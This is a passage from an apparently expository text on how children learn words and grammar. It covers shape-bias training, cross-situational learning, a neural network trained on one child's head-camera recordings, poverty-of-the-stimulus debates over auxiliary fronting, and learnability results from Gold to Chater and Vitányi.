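Researchers do not agree on why children choose the whisk. Children may assume that each thing has one name, or reason that a speaker who wanted the ball would have said "ball". Samuelson and McMurray, in *What does it take to learn a word?*, suggest that children may simply be drawn to the newest thing in view. Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, because children in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues chose the familiar object 89 per cent of the time when they heard its name. But it could determine their choice when they hear a word they don't know. Children can also choose correctly without learning the word. Samuelson and McMurray report that two-year-olds who had just picked the right object were at chance when tested on the word five minutes later.

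### Teaching a bias

The shape bias is the clearest case of a bias that children can learn. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, recruited 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to extend names by shape consistently. Eight of them came in once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of unfamiliar objects. The objects in each pair shared a name and a shape but differed in size, colour and texture.

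The experimenters then named an object and asked for another one, offering three choices: one matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. A child who guessed would choose the same shape 33 per cent of the time. Trained children chose it 88 per cent of the time for the names they had learned, and 70 per cent for new names and new objects. For untrained children, the figures were 36 and 34 per cent. Over eight weeks, the parents of trained children also reported an average of 41 new object names, compared with 14 in the other group.

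A second experiment, again with eight children in each group, showed that the names mattered. Children who played with the same pairs without hearing names learned to match those objects by shape, but did not go on to match new objects that way. Children whose categories depended partly on colour and partly on texture did not match new objects by shape either.

Similar training can produce a different bias. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) spent seven weeks teaching 12 infants names for objects that shared a function, such as cutting Play-Doh, but differed in shape. These infants extended new names by function 58 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for 12 infants who had only played with the objects, but their vocabularies did not grow faster.

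Training may have limits, since an earlier attempt to teach infants to extend names by material failed. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues attribute this failure to children's experience outside the laboratory, where few things are named for what they are made of. Infants may also find material harder to attend to, in which case their earlier dispositions restrict which biases they can learn.

Smith and colleagues recognised a version of this problem, since their account seems to need a learner who already perceives shape as a property that objects can share. They pointed to simulations in which learning categories produced separate dimensions in a similarity space that initially had none, and left open whether children start with a representation of shape or build one. The training also relied on the infants attaching each name to the whole object rather than to part of it.

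### Counting scenes and following the speaker

Children can also learn what a word refers to by comparing the occasions when they hear it. Suppose a child hears "dax" and "fep" when a cup and a shoe are in view, and later hears "dax" and "tup" when a cup and a comb are in view. The child can't tell from either scene alone what "dax" means, but only the cup was there both times. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Infants of 12 and 14 months can do it in the laboratory. After a series of scenes that are each ambiguous, they look longer at the right object than at a wrong one. Samuelson and McMurray describe it as gradually accumulating evidence about which things tend to accompany a word.

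However, cross-situational learning chooses among candidate meanings that the learner already has some way of recognising, like the list of hypotheses in Cordella and Cappelli's program. In this example the child counted cups, but a handle and a curved surface were also in view both times. If a later cup has no handle, the child can rule out "handle", but only if the child was keeping track of handles. Further scenes cannot separate "cup" from "cup parts", because every scene that contains a cup also contains its parts.

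Children can also use cues from the speaker. If an adult says "dax" while looking at a cup, a child who is playing with a comb can work out that the word probably doesn't mean the comb. To do this, the child must assume, as fieldworkers do, that people look at what they are talking about.

Samuelson and McMurray doubt that young children need to reason much about what speakers intend. Toddlers tend to look at whatever is in their mother's hands, and parents often name the thing their child is already looking at. Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that a toddler often has only one or two objects in view when someone names one. This leaves the child with far fewer objects to choose from than an adult would see in a crowded room. Samuelson and McMurray acknowledge that this leads the child to the right object but doesn't rule out more abstract meanings.

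### A network that learned from one child's recordings

One way to test how much innate bias a child needs to learn words is to train a model with few built-in biases on a child's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours.

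Vong and colleagues' model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. To test a word, they gave the model four pictures and took as its answer the one whose list was most similar to the word's. They tested 22 words on frames from the child's recordings, then 64 words on pictures of single objects against a white background.

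| Model | Frames from the recordings | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| The same, with a vision network left at random settings | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The model's score fell to about chance when the utterances no longer matched the frames, so it had learned from what was in view when people spoke. On familiar scenes it came close to CLIP, which was trained on far more data. It did much worse with objects on a white background, scoring above 50 per cent for only 16 of the 64 words.

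Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can make real progress on word meanings without strong biases specific to language, though they add that such biases might still help or might emerge from training. This is fair for words that name visible things. But the training data made the model's task easier, because the child had chosen where to look, the parents had talked about what the child was doing, and the transcripts marked where each word began and ended. The model was also trained to represent frames and utterances differently when they did not occur together, which is itself an inductive bias, though a very general one.

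One of the model's mistakes is the kind that Quine's linguist might make. In these recordings, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model associated "hand" with sand. Other recordings could have corrected this, because hands and sand often appear separately.

### The rivals that remain

Most of these experiments ask a child, or a network, to pick one item from a few. The choice shows which item suits the word best, but not what else the word covers. Soja and colleagues found that two-year-olds who had seen a cup preferred another whole cup to pieces of one, but the children may still have considered the pieces cups. *Portioning-Out and Individuation in Mandarin Non-interrogative wh-Pronominal Phrases* describes a task in which English-speaking three- and four-year-olds counted shoes, one of which was in three parts, and included the separate parts in their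 count. So children may know that a shoe is a solid object but still differ somewhat from adults in what they count as one shoe, and a counting task can reveal this difference.

No question of this kind would reveal whether a child had one of Quine's rival meanings in mind. A child who thinks "blicket" means "undetached part of a T-shaped fitting" will still choose the plastic fitting, which is full of undetached parts, over the loose pieces of copper, which are not part of a fitting. Asking the child to count blickets would not help either, because the child's word for "same" could mean "part of the same fitting", as in Quine's rabbit example. Vong and colleagues mapped the image regions that their network relied on, and the map for "ball" often highlighted the ball, but that region also contains all the ball's parts.

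A child with this odd scheme would never misunderstand anyone or need correcting, so children can learn to talk without ruling it out. A psychologist who says the child means whole fittings is relying on evidence that infants track connected bodies before they can speak, and on simplicity. Evans took simplicity as evidence of meaning, but Quine did not.

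## Do children hear enough to learn grammar without innate help?

Besides words, children have to learn the rules for combining them. Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children end up knowing things about these rules that their data and general learning abilities cannot explain, so part of the knowledge must be innate. This is the poverty of the stimulus argument, the main argument for linguistic nativism. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, collected 13 claims that writers make under this heading, for example that children learn fast, that they always succeed and that they hear adults' slips of the tongue. Several of these would also be true of a good general-purpose learner. In the more interesting version, the writer identifies a particular piece of knowledge and claims that children did not have the evidence to learn it.

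### Which "is" moves to the front?

Chomsky's best-known example concerns yes/no questions. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" by moving "is", an auxiliary verb like "can" and "will". Dupre compares three rules that would produce this question.

| Rule | "The man is tall" | "The man who is tall is in the room" |
|---|---|---|
| Move any auxiliary | Is the man tall? | Either of the questions below |
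| Move the first auxiliary | Is the man tall? | Is the man who tall is in the room? |
| Move the auxiliary of the main clause | Is the man tall? | Is the man who is tall in the room? |

Only the third rule is right for English. A speaker needs to know only the order of the words to use the first-auxiliary rule, but to use the main-clause rule, the speaker must recognise that "the man who is tall" is a single phrase and choose the auxiliary outside it. Counting words would not help, because the subject can be any length ("the man who is taller than the man who is short"). Linguists call this property structure dependence, meaning that grammatical rules refer to phrases and not to the linear order of words.

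Chomsky thought that a child who preferred simple rules and had heard only simple questions would choose the first-auxiliary rule. As with "grue", what counts as simple depends on the terms the learner starts with. A child who already hears sentences as groups of phrases may find the main-clause rule just as simple, but then one has to explain why the child hears them that way.

Children also have more than three rules to exclude. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, mention moving the last auxiliary, or the one whose position in the sentence is a prime number. "Is the big dog scaring the cat that is shaking?" rules out the last-auxiliary rule but fits the first-auxiliary rule. Even "Is the man who is tall in the room?" does not identify the correct rule, as the linguist Robert Freidin pointed out, because the "any auxiliary" rule allows it too.

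### The argument step by step

Dupre sets the argument out as a schema that can be filled in with any piece of grammar. Critics can reject it at several points.

| Step | In the example | How critics reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Target: children acquire a certain piece of knowledge | Rules for questions depend on structure | Children learn something else, such as a stock of sentence patterns |
| Data: they hear a certain sample of speech | Simple questions, and hardly any that would expose the first-auxiliary rule | They hear more decisive sentences, or get more correction, than nativists suppose |
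| Learning: general mechanisms cannot get from the data to the target | A general learner would choose the first-auxiliary rule | General mechanisms are more powerful than that |
| Innate remainder: something innate makes up the difference | Children never consider rules based on word order | This follows from the steps above, so critics reject one of those |
| Specificity: the innate remainder is specific to language | The remainder concerns subjects and clauses | It also serves other kinds of thinking |

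Pullum and Scholz dispute the claim that children rarely hear the sentences they would need to learn grammar. Researchers who build Bayesian learners or neural networks mostly dispute the claim that a learner without innate grammatical knowledge could not learn grammar from what children hear. Tomasello and other linguists who hold usage-based theories, on which children build grammar out of patterns in the speech they hear, tend to dispute the description of the grammar children acquire and the claim that the innate help is specific to language.

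Dupre points out that critics need an answer for every piece of grammar that anyone puts into the schema, while nativists need only one successful case. Even one child who learned the rule without hearing the decisive sentences would be enough. If the sentences do occur, a young child must also be able to notice and use them. The argument is therefore hard to refute in general, but nativists still have to produce one successful case.

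### What children say to Jabba the Hutt

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether 30 children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months used the first-auxiliary rule. One experimenter held a doll of Jabba the Hutt. The other showed the child a picture and said, for example, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." A child using the first-auxiliary rule would say "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Each child had six such sentences to turn into questions.

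| | Younger 15 children | Older 15 children |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 81 | 87 |
| Correct | 31 | 70 |
| An extra auxiliary at the front | 30 | 9 |
| Other errors | 20 | 8 |
| First-auxiliary errors | 0 | 0 |

The children in Crain and Nakayama's first experiment made 67 errors, but never the one that Chomsky's imagined simple learner would make. The most common error was like "Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This could be a problem for Chomsky, since the child may have copied the first "is", and nobody can tell which of the two was copied. The child may also have put "is" at the front as a general question marker, like French *est-ce que*. Crain and Nakayama investigated these errors in a second experiment and concluded that children consider only structure-dependent rules.

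The children in this experiment had been listening to English for at least three years, so the results show what they knew by that age, but not whether they had learned it. They may also have avoided the error simply because "who watching" is an odd sequence of words in English. A child could avoid it just by knowing which words usually follow others.

*Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* (Ambridge, Rowland and Pine, 2008) reports two similar studies in which children occasionally said things like "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" The pattern of doubled auxiliaries also suggested that children were sensitive to which words tend to occur together in the speech they hear. Ambridge and colleagues concluded that the data did not support an innate constraint. A nativist can reply that a few errors are slips, which is how Crain and Nakayama explained many of the errors in their own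 experiment. That is reasonable, but it makes the constraint harder to test, because the prediction that children won't make these errors is hard to refute if every error can be explained away.

### Counting the decisive sentences

The philosopher and linguist Geoffrey Sampson argued that the poverty of the stimulus argument refutes itself. Suppose a linguist claims that children get no evidence for some fact about English. If the linguist learned the fact from English sentences, then the evidence exists and a child could have used it too. If the linguist knows it innately, then the linguist is assuming what the argument was meant to prove. Pullum and Scholz think nativists can avoid this problem with the weaker claim that the evidence exists but is too rare for a child to rely on, which makes the dispute about how rare it is.

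Chomsky had said that a person might go a lifetime without encountering a decisive example. Pullum and Scholz found one in the fifteenth question of a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" Newspaper text differs from the speech toddlers hear, so they also looked at recordings of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina. One session contained three examples, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Under the first-auxiliary rule, the speaker would have moved "was" instead of "is".

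Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears by the age of three. Betty Hart and Todd Risley had recorded American families and calculated that children in families on welfare, who heard the least speech, heard about 10 million words by that age. At four words per utterance, this makes 2.5 million utterances. About 30 per cent of these, or 750,000, would be questions. If 1 per cent of the questions are decisive, the child hears 7,500 decisive questions. Pullum and Scholz added that even if their estimate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750.

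Legate and Yang replied that the session with three examples was the richest of Nina's 56. Across all 56, they found 14 decisive questions among 46,499 sentences. For another child, Adam, they found four among 20,372. All 18 began with a word like "where" or "what", and in a few, such as "What's that you're drawing?", it is debatable whether an auxiliary has moved across the subject. Neither child's recordings contained a yes/no question of the type in Chomsky's example.

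Legate and Yang also proposed a measure of how much evidence is enough. English-speaking children leave out subjects ("Want juice") until they are about three. On one theory, they learn that English requires subjects from sentences with an empty "there", such as "There is a car outside", in which the subject adds no meaning. About 1.2 per cent of adult sentences are of this type. The youngest children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment were also about three, so Legate and Yang argued that if children learn both rules from decisive sentences, the two kinds of sentence should be about equally common.

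The rates are easier to compare when applied to Pullum and Scholz's 2.5 million utterances. The last row is based on a search by Brian MacWhinney, who found one such yes/no question in about 3 million utterances addressed to children.

| Type of sentence | Rate | Expected by age three |
|---|---|---|
| "There" sentences | 140 in 11,214 | about 31,000 |
| Decisive questions, at Nina's rate | 14 in 46,499 | about 750 |
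| Decisive questions, at Adam's rate | 4 in 20,372 | about 490 |
| Decisive yes/no questions only | 1 in about 3 million | about 1 |

The two sides therefore disagree much less about the numbers than it seems. Legate and Yang's count for Nina is almost exactly the 750 examples that Pullum and Scholz had allowed for in case their estimate was badly wrong. They disagree about whether 750 examples are enough, and whether a child who hears "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" learns anything from it about yes/no questions. Chomsky's claim about a whole lifetime was not much of an exaggeration unless questions with "where" and "what" count as evidence.

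Legate and Yang's measure depends on which sentences children learn from when they work out that English requires subjects. Nearly every adult English sentence has a subject. If children could learn from all of them, the evidence would be overwhelming, and the figure of 1.2 per cent would not show how much a learner needs. Legate and Yang can answer that children evidently do not learn from all of them, or they would stop saying "Want juice" sooner. Their measure also assumes, for no obvious reason, that a child needs about as many examples for one problem as for the other. Still, Legate and Yang were right that finding a few examples does not show that children have enough.

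### Knowing what is not allowed

A child could at least hear a sentence that settles how yes/no questions are formed, but for some other knowledge of grammar, no sentence a child hears could be decisive. For example, an English speaker can turn "Selim will sell his car" into a question by replacing "his car" with "what" and moving "what" and "will" to the front, which gives "What will Selim sell?" The same steps turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell and his bike?" Its meaning is fairly clear, but English speakers all reject it. The linguist John Robert Ross described this constraint and several others in 1967. According to Dupre, linguists have found constraints of this kind in every language they have examined.

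Pullum and Scholz treat the problem of how children know what a language forbids as separate from the problem of rare evidence, and they only sketch an answer. They discuss "Who did they think that was available?", which standard English forbids. They suggest that children may learn which words can go together one pattern at a time. Children hear "more than was available" and "things that were available", but never a verb like "think" followed by "that was available", so they never start to say it and do not need to know that it is forbidden.

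However, children go beyond the patterns they hear. Crain and Nakayama mention "Who deaded my kitty cat?", an example of a type of error that starts at about three and lasts until at least seven. If children turn "dead" into a verb, a theory of cautious learning must explain why they don't also form questions about only one of the two items in "his car and his bike". They might notice that adults never ask such questions, but how much a learner can safely conclude from this is partly a mathematical question.

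### Correction as feedback

Children who say "deaded" eventually stop, perhaps because adults correct them. Such correction is a form of behavioural feedback, because adults can respond only to what the child says, not to the rule behind it.

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended mostly on whether a child's statement was true. One mother approved of "He a girl" because the person was a girl. Another child's grammatical "There's the animal farmhouse" met with disapproval because the building was a lighthouse. Crain and Nakayama point out that children normally ignore direct corrections of their grammar. The psychologist David McNeill described a child who said "Nobody don't like me". After the mother had told the child eight times to say "Nobody likes me", the child replied, "Nobody don't likes me."

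Later researchers found that parents do respond somewhat differently, on average, to children's ungrammatical sentences. For instance, they may be more likely to rephrase them. In 1993 the psychologist Gary Marcus calculated that this difference was too weak to be much use, because a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from the replies that it was ungrammatical. He also found that no type of feedback reached all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error.

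But Marcus assumes that the child learns only from how often each type of reply occurs. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued in 2003 that a single reply can be enough if the adult repeats what the child meant in the correct form, because the child can then compare the two sentences and see where they differ. In recordings of five children aged two to four who were learning English or French, adults rephrased sentences with errors more often than they repeated correct ones. The children often took up the correction in their next remark. This is good evidence that some children get feedback and use it.

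Children probably do not need adults to correct them to learn grammar. Dupre cites research on Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea, who do not treat infants as partners in conversation, and on Samoan families, where adults rarely have long exchanges with infants. There is no evidence that these children learn to talk any later or less well. In any case, adults can correct only the errors that children make. If children never say "What will Selim sell and his bike?", adults cannot correct it, so correction cannot explain how children know it is wrong.

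### Laurence and Margolis against usage-based accounts

Philosophers have often attacked the poverty of the stimulus argument by disputing a single example. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, defend it by stressing how many examples there are. They imagine an "empiricist learner", which among other things has no innate knowledge or biases specific to language or any other subject. Many sets of rules fit what the child hears. The correct set is often not the simplest or most natural, and the data that would identify it are often unavailable. An empiricist learner would therefore not reliably arrive at the right grammar, whereas children do.

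One of their examples comes from Spanish. "Juan hizo arreglar el carro" means that Juan had someone fix the car, and adding "a Maria" identifies Maria as the one who fixed it. "Juan hizo afeitar a Pedro" means that Juan had someone shave Pedro. A sensible learner would expect to add "a Maria" here too, but Spanish speakers reject the result and use a different construction ("Juan hizo que Maria afeitase a Pedro"). One possible general explanation is that two phrases beginning with "a" could leave listeners unsure who shaved whom, but critics would have to find such an explanation for each of a great many patterns.

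Laurence and Margolis also use the psychologist Karin Stromswold's research on auxiliaries. English auxiliaries look very much like ordinary verbs, as in "he has eaten cookies" and "he has cookies". A child who confused the two might notice that "He did eat" becomes "He didn't eat" and then say "He didn't a few things". Stromswold searched 66,000 utterances with auxiliaries from 14 children and found no errors of this sort. Laurence and Margolis add that English has 23 auxiliaries, which can be put in more than 10²² orders, only 99 of them grammatical. This count is weaker evidence than the absence of errors. As they acknowledge, it covers orders of words and not sets of rules, and a learner who repeated only the combinations it had heard would never have to search through them.

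Usage-based theorists think children do begin with something close to this. On Tomasello's account, a child who has heard "Is the bird cleaning?" and "Is the fish swimming?" stores a pattern with slots, "Is [thing] [action]ing?" The child forms another pattern, "the [thing] who's [property]", from phrases like "the bird who's big". Because this second pattern describes a thing, it can fill the [thing] slot in the first. The child can then ask "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" without having heard a question of that type and without moving an auxiliary.

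In *Teaching the unlearnable*, Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) point out that children do hear the two patterns they would need to combine. Recordings of speech to 12 children aged two and three contained about 1,300 questions of the form "Is X doing Y?" and 17 phrases like "the man who's driving". The second count would be much larger if it included similar phrases such as "the one that you like". The researchers then tried to teach children to combine the patterns. In five sessions, 122 children aged four to six practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's sad", while the others practised "the sad bird".

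Afterwards, the first group got 44 per cent of the complex questions right and the second group 40 per cent, not a reliable difference. In each group of 61, about two-thirds of the children (41 and 42) got at least one question right. Many had probably known how to ask such questions before the training, so they had little left to learn from it. The first group put in an extra auxiliary in 13 per cent of answers, against 28 per cent for the second, but the researchers thought of making this comparison only after they had seen the data. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for or against the theory.

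The theory explains why children don't make first-auxiliary errors. A child who puts "the crocodile who's hot" into a slot has no reason to take it apart. But treating the phrase as a unit is already most of what nativists mean by structure dependence, and they will ask why children form patterns out of phrases and not out of strings like "who's hot eating". The usage-based answer is that phrases, unlike such strings, correspond to things people want to talk about. This answer is quite convincing for the crocodile example but less helpful for Selim's car, which is also something people want to talk about.

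The two sides also disagree about what children learn. To show how unnatural grammar can be, Laurence and Margolis give the analysis of "John likes Mary" from one of Chomsky's later theories and remark that a two-year-old would hardly think of it first. A usage-based theorist can agree and conclude that two-year-olds have a different grammar. As with Quine's Danish schoolboys, both kinds of grammar might fit everything the children say.

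Laurence and Margolis are right that one good explanation of yes/no questions would not defeat the argument. But they make a claim about what every possible empiricist learner could do with a child's data, and they support it mainly by showing that certain obvious guesses would be wrong. Pullum and Scholz, who say they are agnostic about nativism, complained in 2002 that linguists had hardly studied what learners without innate grammar can do. To establish the claim, someone would have to prove limits on such learners or build some and see where they fail.

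### From innate to specific to language

Dupre stresses that even if children hear too little and something innate makes up the difference, the claim that this innate contribution is specific to language needs its own argument. Chomsky's argument in the case of questions is that the main-clause rule refers to subjects and clauses, whereas the first-auxiliary rule requires only the ability to follow word order, which people also use for other things.

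Children might also form the right questions for another reason, which Crain and Nakayama attribute to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Someone who says "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" usually takes it for granted that there is such a boy. If children avoid moving words out of the part of a sentence that gives background information, they will never move the "is" in that phrase. This principle concerns what speakers take for granted rather than clauses, and Crain and Nakayama accept that their results cannot rule it out. They proposed testing sentences such as "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", which do not take any particular boy for granted.

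Errors that children cannot have copied from their parents are good evidence of an innate contribution, but it need not be specific to language. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that he ordered neither. The word-for-word Mandarin equivalent means that he did not order at least one of them. Yet young children learning Mandarin reportedly understand it in the English way, as do children learning Japanese, Russian and Turkish, in which the sentence means the same as in Mandarin. The linguist Stephen Crain and his colleagues think that children start with the meaning that makes the sentence true in fewer situations. If that meaning is too narrow, they will eventually hear someone use the sentence when Ted ordered sushi but not pasta. If they started with a meaning that was too broad, nothing they heard would contradict it. Research on a related problem in Korean did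 not find this preference. Even if the preference is innate, it could be part of a general learning strategy, because starting with a guess that later evidence can correct is useful for learning almost anything.

Deaf children whose families do not sign invent gesture systems, known as home signs, that have many structural properties of spoken languages, although nobody has shown them a language with those properties. In Nicaragua, a full sign language grew out of such systems. These children clearly contribute a great deal themselves. But some of the structure could come from how people think about events, such as who did what to whom, and this would affect their gestures even if nothing in the mind were reserved for language.

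Constraints like Ross's are better evidence for linguistic nativism because, as Dupre notes, it is hard to think of anything outside language that resembles them. But nativists have their own reasons to keep the part specific to language small, since they must explain how it evolved in a biologically short time. Since the 1990s, Chomsky has tried to reduce it to little more than a single operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. That would be much easier to explain as a recent addition to older abilities. However, linguists then have to show how Merge, together with those older abilities, leads every English-speaking child to reject "What will Selim sell and his bike?"

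## What does the mathematics of learning prove about prior assumptions?

To show that no learner without innate grammar could learn a language from the data a child gets, a proof would have to cover every such learner. Several theorems look like proofs of this kind. They model the child as an exactly defined mathematical learner, and their results depend heavily on how success is defined.

### Gold's theorem

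In 1967 E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and learning as a series of guesses. The learner knows which class of languages the target language comes from. It receives sentences of the target one at a time and guesses the language after each. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence of the target must eventually appear, and no others may. Gold called such a sequence a text. A learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, though it need not know that it has reached that point. To learn a class, it must identify every language in the class from every text for that language.

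Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) explains the proof with a chain of growing languages. Suppose the first language contains only "She is tall", the second adds "She is very tall", the third adds "She is very, very tall", and so on. The infinite language allows any number of "very"s.

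To defeat the learner, an opponent repeats "She is tall" until the learner guesses the first language, then adds "She is very tall" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the second language, and so on. If the learner never makes the right guess at some stage, the opponent repeats the same sentences forever, and the learner fails on that finite language. Otherwise, the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the infinite language, even though the opponent has presented a valid text for it.

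*Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) describes the two ways to fail as two characters. Bold Bonnie sometimes guesses an infinite language, and if the target is a finite part of it, no sentence she hears can correct her. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits, so she never gets an infinite target right. Connie's strategy always works if all the languages in the class are finite, but adding a single infinite language makes the class impossible to learn.

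In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from text. For each language in the class, some finite set of its sentences must rule out every other language in the class that lies wholly inside it. The infinite "very" language has no such set, because any finite sample of it is one of the finite languages.

### Why the theorem does not show that grammar is innate

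Gold's learner gets only positive examples. If an informant also tells it, for every possible string of words, whether the string belongs to the language, it can identify far larger classes of languages. Scholz points out that parents' occasional corrections don't amount to such an informant, which must eventually cover every string. What the learner can identify also depends on whether the examples can come in any order. Gold found that if only fairly simple computer programs may produce the sequence of positive examples, a learner can identify every language whose sentences a computer can list.

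Johnson shows that the proof of Gold's theorem covers every learner, including those with poor memories, strong preferences or an innate grammar. Many critics have therefore been wrong to dismiss the theorem on the grounds that Gold's learner had unlimited memory or no biases. The difficulty comes from how the languages in the class relate to one another, not from complicated sentences. A learner can identify English simply by always guessing English, however complicated its sentences are. The theorem can also apply to more than bare strings, because a "sentence" could include a description of its meaning and setting.

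Nativists argue from the theorem that, since children do learn from positive examples, something innate must restrict the languages they consider. Johnson replies that this argument uses "learn" in two senses. For children, it means that nearly any normal child, in nearly any normal home, acquires something close enough to the language by about the age of five. Gold required exact success with every text, however perverse, but set no deadline. If two languages share even one sentence, an opponent can repeat that sentence past any deadline, so no learner could be guaranteed to identify the right language in time. Neither kind of success implies the other, and nobody has shown that children would succeed with Gold's perverse texts.

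The class of human languages may well be restricted. It presumably excludes some finite languages, such as one with only three sentences. Gold's theorem does not apply to any finite class, which fits Chomsky's proposal that languages differ only in a limited number of settings. Thirty two-way settings, for example, would allow about a billion languages, and a learner could identify any of them in the limit. But the restriction could equally come from memory, or from how people think about events, because Gold's definitions do not involve innateness.

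### Learning from what nobody says

In 1969 James Horning assumed that the learner hears sentences drawn at random, with fixed probabilities set by a grammar, rather than sentences chosen by an opponent. He showed that the learner can then identify this probabilistic grammar from positive examples alone. Misleading samples remain possible, but their total probability approaches zero as the sample grows.

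The improvement comes from treating the absence of certain sentences as evidence. Suppose one grammar allows ten types of sentence and a second allows those ten plus 90 more, with all types equally likely under each grammar. Each of the ten shared types has a probability of 1/10 under the smaller grammar and 1/100 under the larger one. By Bayes's rule, each sentence of a shared type multiplies the learner's odds in favour of the smaller grammar by ten. A learner that starts at a million to one against the smaller grammar becomes neutral after six such sentences.

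| Sentences heard, all from the ten types | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 for the larger grammar |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 for the larger grammar |
| 6 | even |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1 for the smaller grammar |

Nobody has told this learner that any sentence is wrong. A single sentence from the other 90 types would rule out the smaller grammar, so the learner can also recover from a wrong conclusion.

The evidence is much weaker when the missing sentences would be rare anyway. Suppose the larger grammar adds only one sentence type, which would make up 1 in 10,000 sentences. Each ordinary sentence favours the smaller grammar by a factor of only about 1.0001, so cancelling million-to-one odds against it takes about 138,000 sentences. If the extra type would make up 1 in 3 million sentences, the rate of decisive yes/no questions in MacWhinney's search, cancelling those odds takes about 41 million.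 Even a learner that starts neutral would need about 9 million sentences to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the smaller grammar. Pullum and Scholz estimated that a child hears 2.5 million utterances by the age of three.

A child could learn more from absent sentences by grouping them into broader types. "What will Selim sell and his bike?" is one of many sentences that take one part out of a phrase like "his car and his bike". If grammar allowed them, these sentences together would be much more common than that one question, so a child could learn more from their absence. But the child must first treat them as one type, and the calculation does not explain why a child would. Scholz gives the example of a learner that has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause and concludes that grammar forbids it. Bayes's rule discourages this mistake because the combination would be expected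 to be extremely rare even if grammar allowed it, but the rule does not determine which of the countless absences belong together.

None of this contradicts Gold, whose proof permits examples to come in any order. In a language that allows both "went" and "goed", "went" could appear a billion times before the first "goed", and a learner that relies on absence would wrongly rule out "goed" until then. Chater and Vitányi (2007) argue in *'Ideal learning' of natural language* that including such sequences makes the problem harder than the one children face.

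### An ideal learner

Horning assumed that each sentence is independent of the last, which is untrue of conversation. Chater and Vitányi assume only that some computer program, fed with random coin tosses, could produce the stream of speech. Their learner considers every such program and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. A program that is 20 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a millionth of its weight. The learner predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the programs that fit what it has heard.

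Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such a learner's total error, suitably measured, stays finite even over an endless stream, so it cannot keep making the same kind of mistake at a steady rate. Chater and Vitányi apply this to a subtle constraint in English. People say "John is too stubborn to expect anyone to talk to" but not "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to". A learner that never grasped the difference would keep expecting sentences that nobody says, and its errors would add up without limit. So it must learn to follow the constraint, or something very close to it, from positive examples alone. Chater and Vitányi also prove that the learner can learn to judge whether sentences are grammatical and to produce speech much like what it has heard.

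Chater and Vitányi's theorem is a good answer to the claim that no amount of positive evidence could be enough to learn a language. It does not answer Legate and Yang's question of whether children hear enough in three years, because it sets no useful upper limit on how much speech the learner needs. No computer could carry out the learner's calculations exactly, either, and Chater and Vitányi warn against concluding that children can learn language this way.

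### Structure dependence from one child's recordings

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested a smaller version of the problem on real speech in "The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles" (2011). They took sentences that adults had said to Adam, one of the children whose recordings Legate and Yang searched, and replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary. They then compared several kinds of grammar, including one that listed the sentences, some that built a sentence from left to right without grouping words into phrases, and others that put phrases inside phrases. A grammar scored well if it was short and made the observed sentences probable.

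The simpler grammars did best on the few most frequent types of sentence, but a grammar with phrases did best on the full set. It can use one noun-phrase rule for subjects, objects and the phrase after a preposition, while a grammar without phrases must describe the same patterns separately for each position. The grammar with phrases could also handle questions like "Is the man who is tall in the room?", although the recordings used in the study contained no such questions.

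The comparison shows that data can lead a learner to prefer grammars with phrases, even if that preference isn't built in. But the researchers had included such grammars among the learner's options. They had also supplied the word categories and the preference for short grammars, and had done much of the work of finding good candidates. A nativist can reply that the ability to represent phrases inside phrases is a large part of what needed explaining. Perfors and colleagues accept that this ability may be innate, but answer that people may use it for much besides language.

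The study also did not test how a learner would choose between the rules Chomsky compared. Its grammars produce questions directly and never move an auxiliary. A learner could know that "the man who is tall" is a phrase and still form questions by moving the first "is". So the result bears on whether children could learn that sentences have phrases, but only indirectly on whether they could learn that every rule must depend on phrase structure.

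### No free lunch

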